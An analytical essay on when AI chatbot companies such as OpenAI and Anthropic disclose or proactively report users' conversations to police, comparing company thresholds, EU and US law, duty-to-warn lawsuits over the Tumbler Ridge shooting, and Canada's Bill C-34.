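In an emergency, the Regulation lets EU police obtain some less sensitive data before getting approval, but not chats. They can order a company to hand over subscriber details, such as a name and address, or IP addresses needed solely to identify a user. They can also order it to preserve data of any kind. They can skip prior approval only if they can't get it in time and their national law allows the same in a domestic case. They must then seek approval from a judge or prosecutor within 48 hours. If they don't get it, they must withdraw the order and delete the data or restrict its use.

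Orders for content sometimes get a second check. The issuing authority must notify an authority in the company's country unless the crime took place in the issuing country and the user lives there. In an emergency, the notified authority has 96 hours to object, for example because the data is privileged or because the order would clearly breach fundamental rights. By then the police will have had the data for days, but if the authority objects, they must delete it or restrict its use.

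The company has little say. It receives a certificate that gives the reasons for the emergency but leaves out the summary of the case and the argument that the order is proportionate. Salgado, Propp and Giacometti (2026), in *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework*, point out that the company may therefore be unable to see a legal or factual defect in the order. It can object to obvious errors, or on the grounds that complying would break the law of a non-EU country. The second objection could matter for OpenAI and Anthropic, since Conventus Law says such conflicts most often involve US restrictions on disclosure. The company would have to preserve the data while a court resolved the conflict, which would probably take far longer than eight hours.

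It is unclear whether the Regulation covers chatbots. It applies to services that let users communicate with each other, and to services that store or process data for users if storage is "a defining component" of the service. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) lists AI chatbots among the covered services but adds that companies must decide case by case. Bird & Bird, another law firm, reads the Regulation as excluding online software for which data storage is not essential. The Government of Ireland leaves companies to assess whether they are covered.

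ChatGPT probably qualifies because saved chats, files and memories are central to it, while a simple customer-service bot that discards each conversation probably doesn't. If ChatGPT is covered, OpenAI's January 2026 policy is out of date on this point, since it still directs police outside Ireland to use government-to-government channels.

The new system is also incomplete. By August 2026, only eleven member states, including Ireland and Germany, had passed the national laws it needs, according to Conventus Law. In Europol and Eurojust's survey, 40% of law enforcement respondents were not familiar with the new rules at all.

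### One request under three sets of rules

Suppose at 11 p.m. on a Friday a family reports that a man has forced his former partner into a car. The man's brother says he has been asking ChatGPT about remote cabins. The police have the man's email address. They want his chats from the past two weeks and his recent IP addresses, which might show roughly where he is.

If the FBI's Los Angeles office is handling the case, an agent fills in OpenAI's form. An OpenAI employee decides whether the agent's story is credible and whether two weeks of chats is too much to hand over. OpenAI could send everything within the hour, send only the messages about cabins, or refuse. The agent doesn't have to explain the request to a court afterwards. The disclosure adds one account to the total reported to Congress each year, and the man may not learn of it unless prosecutors use the chats against him.

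If the Los Angeles police are handling the case, the first hour is the same. But they have to give a judge the facts of the emergency by Monday, if the three-day deadline in the law's 2015 text still applies. They have to notify the man by Wednesday, unless the judge lets them wait.

If the kidnapping happened in Munich, where the man also lived, the German police would need a judge's approval to get the chats, assuming that the Regulation covers ChatGPT and that OpenAI's Irish company receives its orders. They would need approval for the IP addresses too, because the shortcut covers only IP addresses used to identify someone, and the police would already know who the man was and want to find out where he was. While they waited, they might be able to order OpenAI to preserve the chats so that he couldn't delete them. If the judge signed at 1 a.m. and the certificate reached Ireland immediately,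 OpenAI would have to deliver the data by 9 a.m. It couldn't refuse just because it found the story unconvincing. The Irish authority wouldn't get a copy of the certificate, because both the crime and the man's home would be in Germany.

Eight hours is a long time in a kidnapping. The Munich police could instead make an ordinary emergency request, which OpenAI's Irish company says it will consider. They might get an answer sooner, without going to a judge.

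German police would have to rely on OpenAI's willingness to help if the emergency were a suicidal user, because a production order must be part of a criminal case. The law is less clear about an announced attack. The Regulation's preamble limits orders to a crime that "has already taken place", although one of its articles mentions crimes that are "likely to be committed". Police could get an order if the threat or the preparation were itself a serious enough crime. Otherwise they would again depend on OpenAI's willingness to help, as American police do.

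## The case for letting the company decide to report

Police won't seek a warrant or make an emergency request if they don't know that anything is wrong. If a man tells only ChatGPT that he is going to attack his former colleagues, OpenAI may be the only party that can warn anyone, and a rule that allows referrals lets it alert the police.

OpenAI could just ban the man. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user. A ban stops him from using ChatGPT to plan the attack, but it leaves him as dangerous as before, and OpenAI can no longer see what he is thinking. He may also open a new account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who do this, but O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, admitted in a letter to Canadian ministers that it found the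 Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

The company also needs the police because it sees only text. It usually can't tell whether a user owns a gun, has a history of violence or is writing a novel. Police can check for guns and past violence, and can ask about the novel. Unless someone combines what the company and the police know, neither may realise how serious the danger is. One of them has to share first, and sending police a few alarming conversations invades privacy much less than sending companies lists of people to watch.

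Even people who want strong privacy for chats tend to accept some company discretion to report them. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) repeated his call for something like an AI privilege but made exceptions for threats to someone's life and plans to harm others.

### How OpenAI reviews a conversation

OpenAI described its process in April 2026. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave, using classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, lists of blocked terms, and software that compares files with known harmful ones. When a system flags a conversation or account, trained staff read the conversation in context and consider any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time.

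The staff have to decide whether the user broke OpenAI's rules and whether they may commit violence. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. If they find a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately, close the person's other accounts and block new ones.

OpenAI's staff investigate a limited number of cases more deeply, assessing the overall risk against what OpenAI calls "structured criteria". Mental-health and behavioural experts advise on the difficult cases. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. Otherwise it bans the user or takes no action.

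Whether a user broke the rules and whether they are dangerous are separate questions. A teenager who tries to trick ChatGPT into explaining pipe bombs may deserve a ban but pose no danger to anyone. A woman who writes that she is going to poison her husband tonight, and asks for no help with it, has arguably not used ChatGPT to commit violence, but the police need to hear about her. OpenAI's process considers the two questions separately, which seems right.

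*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes some milder measures that OpenAI announced in October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. These measures let the company respond to a worrying user without involving the police but, like a ban, they cut off the conversation in which further warning signs would have appeared.

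### How the threshold moved

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" a case to the police if its reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary's letter gives an idea of how reviewers applied a threshold of this kind. When they looked at the Tumbler Ridge user's account in June 2025, they did not find "credible and imminent planning", so they seem to have been looking for something like a plan. A user who wrote that he would shoot his manager at the depot on Friday would have met that standard, but one who wrote for weeks about killing his colleagues without mentioning a day or a weapon probably wouldn't have.

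The February 2026 letter announced looser criteria. OpenAI now allows that a user "may not discuss the target, means, and timing" of an attack and still be about to commit one. OpenAI could therefore refer the second of those two users. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the Tumbler Ridge account under the new criteria if it found the account today.

She also wrote that OpenAI had started refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which was before the attack on 10 February. If the looser criteria were already in use by then, rechecking accounts that OpenAI had recently banned for violence might have caught this one. A company that lowers its threshold should probably recheck its recent bans, because the people it banned may still be dangerous.

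The danger must still be imminent, and it is hard to see how reviewers can judge that when the user has given no date. They presumably rely on how the person writes and whether the messages are getting worse. The old criteria mostly required reviewers to look for particular statements, while the new ones require them to form an opinion about a person. That will catch more attackers, but also more people who are angry, grieving or fascinated by violence and don't intend to hurt anyone.

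OpenAI's "safety summaries" help ChatGPT detect patterns over time by carrying warning signs from one conversation into later ones, so that it can respond more carefully. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A small factual mistake in a summary may do little harm to ChatGPT's reply, but would matter much more if a reviewer relied on it when deciding whether to call the police.

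OpenAI changed the wording again in its April 2026 post, replacing "serious physical harm" with "harm" and "may refer" with "notify". Read literally, "harm" includes minor injuries and perhaps harassment. The broader word may just be loose drafting, since the post is mainly about shootings, bombings and threats to officials. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception is too narrow to allow many of the additional reports anyway. The change to "notify" matters more, because OpenAI now promises to report when its criteria are met. A family suing over an attack could cite that promise if the company had not reported.

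### Why OpenAI treated self-harm differently

In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, which it said was to respect users' privacy "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". That explanation is incomplete, because a conversation about killing a neighbour is just as private. The better reason to treat the two cases differently is that the neighbour is in danger and never agreed to the risk. A suicidal user is confiding a danger to themselves, and might stop confiding if that could bring the police.

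Police can also make a mental-health crisis worse. In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai collected reactions to the August announcement, many of which made this point. She added that police had killed a man earlier that year after he developed psychosis linked to AI.

However, suicide kills more Americans than homicide does, so leaving self-harm out of reporting gives up many possible rescues that the emergency exception would allow.

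Since then, OpenAI has mostly tried to alert people who know the user, starting with the parents of teenagers. Three weeks after the August post, Altman wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. OpenAI launched the notices to parents at the end of September (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). A small team reviews each case, and if it finds signs of acute distress, the parents get an email, a text message and an alert on their phone. OpenAI accepted that some of these would be false alarms and considered that better than staying silent. It was still working out when to contact the police or other emergency services.

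The notices go only to parents whose accounts are linked to their child's. The child has to accept the link and can later remove it, although the parents are then told. Teenagers in the most trouble at home may be the least likely to accept, and for some of them a parent is the wrong person to alert.

Adults got a similar option in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user can nominate one adult as their contact, who has to accept within a week. If the automated system detects serious talk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start the conversation. Staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up, with no quotes or transcripts.

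This is much gentler than a referral. The user chose it, knows it may be about to happen and can remove the contact at any time. But it does nothing for someone who never switched it on, and isolated people may have nobody to nominate.

According to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), the company now also notifies parents when it deactivates a linked account for violent threats or acts of violence online. A parent may know whether there is a gun in the house, and can act on much weaker evidence than the police would need.

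The alerts may not work well. In tests described in Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alerts came. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a nonprofit, ran tests with simulated children and found that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

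Neither group is neutral. The Center says its research is helping Oregon sue OpenAI, and the Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that wants teenagers kept off ChatGPT for now. But Common Sense Media also advised OpenAI on the parental controls, so it isn't simply hostile to them. Test accounts have little history, which may make them harder to assess than a real teenager's. Even so, explicit talk of suicide should be easy to recognize, and the failure suggests OpenAI can't yet count on its alerts to replace the referrals it decided not to make.

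### Anthropic's wider wording

Anthropic changed its privacy policy for consumer accounts on 8 July 2026. ConductAtlas, a website that compares versions of company policies, shows the old and new text. The January version let Anthropic disclose personal data to third parties if it decided that this was "necessary to protect the health and safety of you or any other person", among other reasons. The July version names law enforcement. It lets Anthropic share data when it has a "good-faith belief" that this is "reasonably necessary" for any of several purposes, including preventing serious harm to a person or property and addressing "fraud or other illegal activity".

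Anthropic's January privacy policy did not require a warrant for disclosures to protect someone's safety, so *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a post that LessWrong rejected, is wrong to claim that good faith replaced a warrant. The new policy is broader in some ways, though. It now covers harm to property and illegal activity in general, and its "reasonably necessary" standard is easier to meet than the earlier "necessary". Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* understates the change by telling users only that the company has "added clarity" about when it may share data.

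The new wording fits awkwardly with Anthropic's promise about government requests. If a detective asks for a user's chats about a burglary, Anthropic will insist on legal process, because nobody is in imminent physical danger. If Anthropic comes across the same chats itself, the privacy policy lets it send them to the detective unprompted. This doesn't formally contradict the promise, which covers only requests, but it gives the user less protection when the company takes the initiative than when the police do.

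As a safeguard, Anthropic states in its policy that it doesn't make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people by automated processing alone. A referral to the police would presumably count as such a decision, so a person at Anthropic should be involved. A flag can still affect a user whom nobody reports, because Anthropic may train its models on flagged conversations even if the user has opted out of training.

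OpenAI has published a threshold for calling the police, which gives users some idea of when it will do so, although its privacy policy allows it much wider discretion. Anthropic's privacy policy lists purposes for which it may share data, so users can't tell from it how serious a situation must be before Anthropic acts. The table applies both companies' wording to some invented users.

| What the user writes | OpenAI, August 2025 | OpenAI, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
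| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He will shoot his manager on Friday with his father's rifle | May refer | Refers | May share |
| He wants to kill his colleagues (for weeks, with no day or weapon) | Probably no referral | Refers if reviewers think an attack is imminent | May share |
| She will kill herself tonight | No referral | No referral for adults; parents first for teenagers | May share |
| He will burn down an empty warehouse tonight | Probably no referral | Probably no referral | May share |
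| He is selling stolen phones | No referral | No referral | May share |

Anthropic may well report far fewer of these people than its policy allows. The Stored Communications Act, if it covers Claude, would usually bar Anthropic from volunteering the chats about the phones, and the ones about the warehouse if nobody was at risk. How much the policy allows matters most if the Act doesn't apply.

### A rule that the company writes and applies

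The obvious objection to this arrangement is that a private company decides whose private writing the police will read. In August 2025, some critics Al-Sibai quoted predicted that OpenAI would start by reporting threats to others and then expand under pressure from the public and governments. They were at least partly right. Altman's plan to contact the authorities about suicidal teenagers came within three weeks, and OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting violence within about six months. O'Leary sent her letter two days after Canadian ministers pressed the company at a meeting. The ministers had a say in the rule, unlike the hundreds of millions of users it affects.

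The changes may all have been improvements. OpenAI says it gets advice from psychologists, psychiatrists, and experts in civil liberties and law enforcement. It can also correct a bad threshold in months, whereas Congress still hasn't changed parts of the 1986 Stored Communications Act that stopped making sense long ago. But a company can also make its rule worse in months.

Secrecy is a related problem. OpenAI publishes a one-sentence threshold, but its April post doesn't list the structured criteria behind it. There's a decent reason to withhold them, since a list would help attackers avoid saying anything that meets the criteria. That reason doesn't apply to results, such as how many referrals were false alarms. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law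 enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the announcement doesn't commit the company to any particular figures. OpenAI could also choose examples in which a referral saved someone and leave out those in which police frightened someone who was writing fiction.

The company's commercial interests could push it either way. Families suing over the Tumbler Ridge attack allege that OpenAI's safety reviewers recommended telling the Canadian police, and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled them. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also accuse Altman and Chris Lehane, who leads that team, of approving decisions on referrals. O'Leary says the case did not meet the threshold. If the allegations are true, the process OpenAI described in April leaves out the people who make the final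 decision.

The lawsuits create the opposite incentive. A company that faces a negligence claim whenever it stays silent will want to report more people, including many who are harmless. In 2025 Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told critics of the referral policy that it was a predictable result of blaming OpenAI for what unwell users did. The two pressures are unlikely to balance out, and companies will probably report too little until an attack makes the news and too much afterwards. They could reduce the problem by keeping public-affairs staff out of individual cases, and by recording the reviewers' recommendation and the reasons whenever an executive overrules it.

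The user also has no good way to contest a referral. OpenAI lets people appeal enforcement decisions such as bans, which users discover when they can't log in. But someone OpenAI has reported may not find out until an officer arrives. Anthropic's commitment to notify users doesn't solve this, because it applies when a government requests their data, not when a company refers a user on its own initiative.

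The companies would clearly be right to reply that warning a dangerous user before the police have acted is reckless, but that is a much weaker reason for never telling the user. A company could adapt the notice rule California sets for its own agencies and tell the user a few months later, unless the police object.

Later notice would also let users correct mistakes. The company chooses which messages to send, and the selection can mislead. The lawyer for a Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported complains that investigators received only his client's prompts, without ChatGPT's replies. Al-Sibai raises the possibility of someone posing as another person and typing threats so that armed police go to that person's home. Reviewers who see only the account might not be able to detect this.

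The companies' best answer to all of these objections is that a referral is only a tip. The police decide whether to act on it, and they normally still need a warrant to search the user's home or get the rest of the account. OpenAI says that the police and others bring "critical authority, context and real-world reach" that it lacks. This is a good answer if officers treat the referral as sceptically as a call from a stranger. But they may trust it more, because it comes from a large company whose trained reviewers have read the conversation and concluded that someone is about to get hurt.

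## The case for a duty to report set by law

OpenAI and Anthropic can each change their threshold for calling the police whenever they like. If a man describes the same plan to two chatbots, one company may report him and the other may not. Supporters of a legal duty to report think that a decision about public safety shouldn't depend on which chatbot someone uses. They want a legislature to write one rule after a public debate and require every company to follow it.

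A company's rule also covers only its own users. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI told a court that the Tumbler Ridge attacker complained about newer versions of ChatGPT and wrote that she would use another AI model. OpenAI said her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If she did take her violent conversations elsewhere, no policy at OpenAI could have caught them.

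A statute would make it riskier for executives to overrule their staff. British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September 2026. Like the victims' families, the province alleges that OpenAI's management rejected its reviewers' advice to alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the province's lawyers: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." No court has tested the allegation, and the province relies on judge-made negligence law, not on a statute that required the call.

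Canadian politicians have pressed the case hardest. Marc Miller, the federal minister for culture and identity, cited the Tumbler Ridge shooting before a parliamentary committee and said that if platforms can't meet a basic standard, "we have a hell of a problem as a society". The Canadian Press reports in *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) that David Eby, British Columbia's premier, gave the province's full support to 30 lawsuits by witnesses to the shooting. Sharma reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026) that Eby's attorney general has asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to create "a pathway to human accountability for AI's actions".

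British Columbia has a stake in this. It wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a new school, and OpenAI's lawyers point out that the case also involves the province's own police, schools and mental-health services. But the argument for a common rule doesn't depend on who was most to blame at Tumbler Ridge.

The companies might benefit too. At present OpenAI risks a lawsuit if it stays silent and public anger if it reports someone harmless. A statute could specify when it should report and protect it from lawsuits over those reports.

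### Reporting duties that already exist

Legislatures often require private parties to report certain information to the authorities. In Canada, doctors must report suspected child abuse, banks must report suspicious transactions, and internet companies must report child sexual abuse material they find on their systems. These duties differ in how much searching and guessing they require.

US law requires a company to report child abuse material once it has "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence, but expressly does not require it to monitor users or search for the material. Because the material is itself illegal, the company does not have to predict what the user will do next. A company with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly fails to report.

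The statute that requires companies to report child abuse material defines those companies using categories from the Stored Communications Act. So if courts decide that ChatGPT falls outside that Act, OpenAI might no longer have a legal duty to report this material, although it would surely continue to do so.

Banks have a heavier duty because they must monitor their customers' accounts. A Canadian bank must report a transaction if it has reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering or terrorist financing, and it can't warn the customer. The report goes to a federal agency, the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre, which decides whether to pass it to the police. American financial firms file millions of similar reports a year with a bureau of the US Treasury, and most never lead to a prosecution. Banking shows that a legislature can order a whole industry to watch its customers,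 and will accept many reports about innocent people when it does.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a general duty to report threats. It applies to hosting services, meaning companies that store information users supply, at their request. If such a company becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is only likely to happen, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. The Act doesn't allow governments to impose a general obligation to monitor users.

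Whether Article 18 covers chatbots depends on that definition of hosting. When a user saves a chat or uploads a file to ChatGPT, OpenAI stores information the user supplied, so the article arguably covers the user's side of a saved conversation. The definition fits the chatbot's replies less well, because the user didn't supply them. It also fits temporary chats badly, since OpenAI keeps those for its own purposes after the user has finished with them. A court could also decide that a chatbot is a different kind of service.

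If Article 18 does apply, OpenAI's threshold is too high for European users. The article requires only a suspicion, and the danger doesn't have to be imminent. OpenAI would have to report a man who writes for weeks that he wants to kill his colleagues if its reviewers suspect he will do it, even if he never mentions a day or a weapon. It wouldn't have to report a suicidal user, because the article covers only crimes.

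### The therapist's duty

The precedent plaintiffs cite most is about therapy. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name Tatiana Tarasoff, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist told the campus police, who held Poddar briefly and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

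After a patient killed Tatiana Tarasoff, her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they determine, or should have determined by the standards of their profession, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. California later limited this duty by statute to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, and let therapists meet it by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police. Some other states allow therapists to give a warning but don't require it.

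The failure in *Tarasoff* was that nobody warned the woman in danger. The psychologist had called the police, although people often cite the case as creating a duty to do that. A chatbot law modelled on the case would have to let companies contact victims directly. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, Congress would have to change its emergency exception, which doesn't allow that.

### Lawsuits over a failure to warn

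British Columbia's complaint relies on *Tarasoff* for its first claim, that OpenAI negligently failed to warn law enforcement. Sharma counts it as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against OpenAI in the same federal court, after seven from families in April and thirty more on 2 September. The province also makes claims that don't depend on comparing OpenAI to a therapist, including that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly, and that it supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had already banned for violent misuse.

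OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits. In a motion that became public on 7 December 2026, its lawyers deny that it has the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". They also say that ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures may help OpenAI against the claim that ChatGPT assisted her, but they are less helpful on the duty to warn because they also show how often the system detected that something was wrong.

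OpenAI's argument about an identifiable person is probably its strongest. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood. He killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had threatened no child in particular. If the Tumbler Ridge attacker never told ChatGPT whom she meant to shoot, *Thompson* is a serious obstacle.

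The victims' families could reply that *Thompson* was about warning a whole neighbourhood, which is impractical, while OpenAI could have told the RCMP with one call. OpenAI's staff also assessed the user somewhat as a therapist would, by reading what she wrote, judging how dangerous she was and closing her account as a result. But they never met her, they have no professional standard by which a court could judge their decision, and they deal with hundreds of millions of people.

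A patient's confidentiality comes with the therapist's duty to protect others, so Altman's call for an AI privilege makes it harder for OpenAI to explain why it shouldn't accept a similar duty. By the same logic, courts that refuse to give chatbots a professional's privilege, as Rakoff did with Claude, have less reason to impose a professional's duty.

No court has ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn about the attacker. The 3 December order in the Tumbler Ridge litigation dealt only with what the public may read. OpenAI has argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses are. The location could matter a great deal, because Canadian courts may be more willing to count a threat against a group. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada treated sex workers in one part of Vancouver as an identifiable group and let a psychiatrist break lawyer-client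 confidentiality over a man's plans to kill them. A school's pupils could be such a group too. But *Smith* only allowed a professional to disclose a threat, and requiring a company to do so would go further.

In Florida, a woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker. OpenAI responds that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

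Even if the plaintiffs win, negligence law is a poor way to set a reporting rule. A jury decides after someone has died, when the warning signs look obvious, and companies must infer from each verdict what to do next time. The claim based on OpenAI's public promises could also unfairly favor companies that never promised to refer anyone, since they would be harder to sue. A statute could avoid both problems.

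### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

Canada has come close to writing such a statute. In 2021 its government consulted on a plan that would have made platforms monitor content and report some of it to the police within tight deadlines. The law professor Michael Geist recounts in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way* that critics said this would cause over-reporting and turn companies into agents of the police, and that the government started again. The bill that followed exempted private messages and required no proactive searching. It died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

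The government introduced the current bill on 10 June 2026, arguing that voluntary action by companies "has not kept pace" with online harms (Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*). The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and the larger chatbots that can simulate a human-like relationship. It keeps the private-messaging exemption for social media but does not extend it to chatbots. Geist thinks chatbot conversations are much more like private messages than public posts, and had warned against covering them in the earlier bill for that reason.

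Section 17 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The guidelines must also cover what information to send and how.

That threshold is much lower than OpenAI's. In Canadian criminal law, grounds to suspect something require only a reasonable possibility, not a probability, and here the company need only suspect a risk, which doesn't have to be imminent. Read literally, this would cover many angry people who will never hurt anyone. The Commission would have to narrow it in its guidelines. Before issuing them, it must consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner, and if it rejects a recommendation from the Privacy Commissioner, it must explain why.

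Section 17 would not oblige a company to report anybody. Breaking the Act or its regulations can cost a company up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Defying a Commission order is an offence, with a fine of up to C$20 million or 5% of revenue, whichever is greater. Ignoring the guidelines carries no penalty. The main risk would be in court, where a bereaved family could cite them as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

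Guidelines also can't override the laws that restrict disclosure. Under Canada's federal privacy law, a company that wants to report a user on its own initiative generally needs an emergency or reasonable grounds to *believe* that the information relates to a crime. Some reports that section 17 encourages may meet neither condition. A binding duty would solve this, because the privacy law allows disclosures that another law requires. But a Canadian duty wouldn't change US law. The Stored Communications Act's emergency exception covers disclosure to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as a US federal, state or local agency. If the Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI may have to send its warnings to the RCMP through the FBI.

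The bill does require disclosure. Under section 58, which applies to chatbots, each company must submit a digital safety plan to the Commission. The plan must describe the criteria and processes, "if any", by which the company decides whether to notify the police. It must also give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances of each. The company must publish the plan, leaving out the circumstances and anything else about a notification that could prejudice an investigation. It can also leave out trade secrets and confidential technical information, which a company might argue include its criteria.

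This would still be better than OpenAI's promised safety report, because OpenAI will choose the figures for that report. But the required information doesn't include what happened after a referral, so a company could report 300 notifications without anyone learning how many were false alarms. A company with no criteria would also comply by stating that it has none.

Section 51 is binding and requires a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to harm themselves or commit an act that could cause death or serious injury. The chatbot must then direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is open at the time and staffed by humans. This would help some people whom the police would only frighten, but it wouldn't protect the people around a user who ignores the referral.

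This is hard to reconcile with section 12, under which nothing in the Act requires a company to search proactively for harmful content. A chatbot can't interrupt a user who mentions killing someone unless software checks every message for such statements. The company could run these checks without storing the results or showing them to staff. But it will probably keep the results, and will then have a list of users who said alarming things.

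Section 52 could matter even more, because it requires companies to take any measures that the Commission sets by regulation for the same situations. A future Commission might try to make police notification one of those measures, which would turn the guidance into a duty without a vote in Parliament. It would have to consult the Privacy Commissioner first only if it thought this appropriate, whereas it must do so for the guidelines. A court would probably object that Parliament had dealt with police notification separately, since the bill leaves the question of a binding duty to a later review. The minister must start that review within three years of the review clause taking effect, and the resulting report must recommend whether to impose a duty.

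The requirements for that review favour a yes answer. The review must assess, with the RCMP's input, how well companies' measures ensure that dangerous content reaches the police. It could also count the people whom companies reported needlessly, but it doesn't have to.

As of 5 December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can probably pass the bill in whatever form it wants. Debate has focused mostly on a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hatred, and much less on police reporting. An opposition MP quoted in Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) said the government itself estimates that getting the regulator working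 could take 12 to 18 months or more. A recommendation on a binding duty is therefore unlikely before about 2030.

### Missing context and too many reports

In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, opposes a binding duty. He argues that the existing duties on banks and internet providers are a bad comparison, because those companies report something they have found, whereas a chatbot company would have to interpret language and predict behaviour. Clinicians find this hard even when they know a patient's psychiatric history and access to weapons, and OpenAI usually knows neither about a user.

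Diab expects a legal duty to report to cause over-reporting. A company facing penalties for failing to report will send the police anything ambiguous, because a needless report does it almost no harm. Police who already struggle with the volume of digital evidence would have to work out which reports matter. An Epoch Times opinion article from a Canadian civil-liberties group predicts the same reaction to Bill C-34's fines. Diab also thinks that people would stop confiding in chatbots if any remark could lead to a police report.

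His point about context is weaker than it first appears. He notes that the police in Tumbler Ridge already knew about the attacker's mental-health crises and the guns in her home. That can equally be an argument for telling them about the chats, since they were the ones able to connect the chats with what they already knew. A reporting duty requires the company only to notice when somebody better informed should look into a conversation, not to predict violence accurately. The law asks roughly the same of a doctor who sees an odd bruise on a child.

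Over-reporting is the more serious objection, and careful drafting can only reduce it. A law could penalise knowing failures to report but not honest misjudgements, as the US statute on child abuse material does. It could also require a human to read each conversation before the company reports it, and make companies publish how many of their reports were false alarms. Companies would still have some incentive to over-report, because executives would fear news coverage of a case they had failed to report.

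Some commentators propose that companies send worrying conversations to an independent triage body, whose trained threat assessors would pass only the serious ones to the police. They model this body on the Canadian agency that receives banks' reports. Police would see far fewer harmless chats, and the body would gain experience that no company has, because it would see cases from all of them.

Diab accepts that this could reduce over-reporting and make somebody clearly accountable. But he objects that the agency would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations, and would still judge fragments of text without the context of the person's life. He is right about the scanning, but OpenAI already scans conversations, so for its users the agency would mainly change who reads the results. Whether the agency would lack context depends on its design. If the law let its assessors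 check police and firearms records, they would have the context that the company lacks, although they would also become a powerful new holder of sensitive information.

Diab would prefer that governments negotiate voluntary standards with each company. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to set up a direct line to the RCMP, consult outside experts and review past cases. Bill C-34 is fairly close to Diab's position, but it uses guidelines instead of negotiated agreements. Neither approach does much about a company that refuses to take part.

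### When a company searches for the government

In the United States, a binding duty could also conflict with the Fourth Amendment. OpenAI can scan chats without a warrant because the amendment restrains only the government. If the law required the scans, a court might treat OpenAI as the government's agent. Each scan would then be a warrantless search of someone under no suspicion.

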